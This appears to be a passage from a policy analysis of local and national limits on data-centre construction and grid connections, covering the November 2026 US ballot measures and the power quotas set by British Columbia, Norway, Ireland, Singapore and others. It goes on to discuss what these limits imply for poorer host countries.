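### The American votes of November 2026

In the United States, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026, and only one result favoured the industry. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, all of which voters rejected. The broadcaster CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), was therefore not quite right to say that all 41 would restrict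 construction.

Voters approved 27 of the other 28 measures:

- five full bans and 12 partial ones
- three moratoriums of six months, all in Maine
- two zoning rules, two requirements for voter approval and one for financial guarantees
- two non-binding statements of opposition

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Of the 13 measures that would have favoured data centres, seven were non-binding. The votes are better evidence of how unpopular data centres have become than of how much construction will stop.

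Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. The state already has more than 200 operating, and none of the kinds of measure Bonatesta lists would shut them down.

Power shortages were only part of the reason for limiting data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution, and Trapnell adds concerns about water, noise, land and pressure on local grids. These voters had electricity but objected to what data centres might do to its price and to their surroundings. A town that rejects a data centre may not keep it off the grid, since the developer may build in the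 next county and draw on the same power stations.

### Why working sites kept their power

| Place | Limit on new sites | Effect on existing sites | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, mining | Ban, with 1,403 MW of requests suspended | None | Since December 2022, now permanent |
| British Columbia, AI | 300 MW in two years, 145 MW per request | Expansions of 10 MW or more count towards the limit | Since February 2026 |
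| Norway, all data centres | No new applications, but approved sites may connect | None | November 2026 to August 2027 |
| Iceland, mining | All requests refused | Supply reduced to some data centres and other industry | From December 2021, end unclear |
| Ireland, all data centres | Near-freeze, then connection with own generation | None | November 2021 to December 2025, then conditions |
| Singapore, all data centres | Freeze, then 80 MW and 200 MW by competition | None | From 2019, eased in 2022 |
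| US towns | Bans, size limits and moratoriums | None | Six months in three towns, mostly open-ended elsewhere |

Except in Iceland, the problem was future demand for power. Governments could solve it by refusing new applicants, who had not yet spent billions on chips and had no power contracts to enforce. Cutting power to a working site would have meant breaking a promise, and perhaps facing a lawsuit, to prevent a future shortage.

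A ban on new data centres does not affect training runs at existing ones. It may help the owners of existing sites by keeping competitors out. Those sites' grid connections also become more useful over time, because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

British Columbia has also prepared to cut power to AI sites, but with their consent. According to BLG, winning bidders must be willing and able to reduce their demand on 24 hours' notice. That is plenty of time to save a training run. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* shows that, before the final evaluation, bidders can revise both their price and the amount of power they are willing to give up.

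Kervin (2026) reports in *Ontario proposes its highest power rate for data centres* that Ontario wants existing as well as new data centres to pay the full cost of their electricity and of the infrastructure that supplies it. This would protect other customers but would not close a site whose chips earn dollars for each kilowatt-hour they use.

Quotas like British Columbia's also allow large AI training runs. A single 145 MW site could repeat Grok 4's training in well under 100 days. British Columbia's quota would rule out a one-gigawatt site, but neighbouring Alberta gave 970 MW to a single project. That project and a 230 MW one took all the power Alberta had set aside for large new users until 2028, so the next developer would have to look further away.

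### What might carry over to a poorer host

These limits are good evidence that a government can want AI and still restrict it. Norway paused new applications even though it feared losing investment. British Columbia counts AI among its priorities for economic growth, yet gives it less power than single projects elsewhere use. If rich places impose limits without having blackouts, a government whose citizens lose power every evening has a much stronger reason to do so.

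It is also easier for a weak state to refuse a data centre a grid connection than to find hidden miners. A 100 MW data centre needs a substation and a high-capacity power line, so it can't be spread among balconies and disused factories as mining machines can. The grid operator can stop it by not connecting the line. A poor country's utility can also act early, as Ethiopia's state power company did when it stopped signing new mining contracts a year before the drought.

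Rich places like British Columbia and Singapore could refuse projects because they had others to choose from. British Columbia had thousands of megawatts of other projects waiting, and Singapore had 20 proposals. A poor country may have no other customer offering to pay for 100 MW in dollars. Its leaders may also gain personally from a deal, or want the prestige of hosting a famous technology company.

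Countries also differ in who can limit data centres. Ireland's regulator maintained a near-freeze for four years even though official policy was against a moratorium. Ohio voters could overrule their own councils. Where the president appoints the head of the utility and there are no local referendums, a developer may need to persuade only one person. But this also makes the developer's position less secure later, because the next president may have no obligation to it.

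How early a government learns of demand may matter most. Statnett and BC Hydro knew years ahead how much power applicants wanted, so their governments could limit demand before it arrived. Kazakhstan left AI data centres out of its electricity forecast for 2026. A country that plans this way may discover that it lacks the power only when the grid fails, with the data centre already running. The government would then have to choose between cutting power to the data centre and cutting power to homes. Norway, Ireland and Singapore have so far avoided that choice by using orderly queues.
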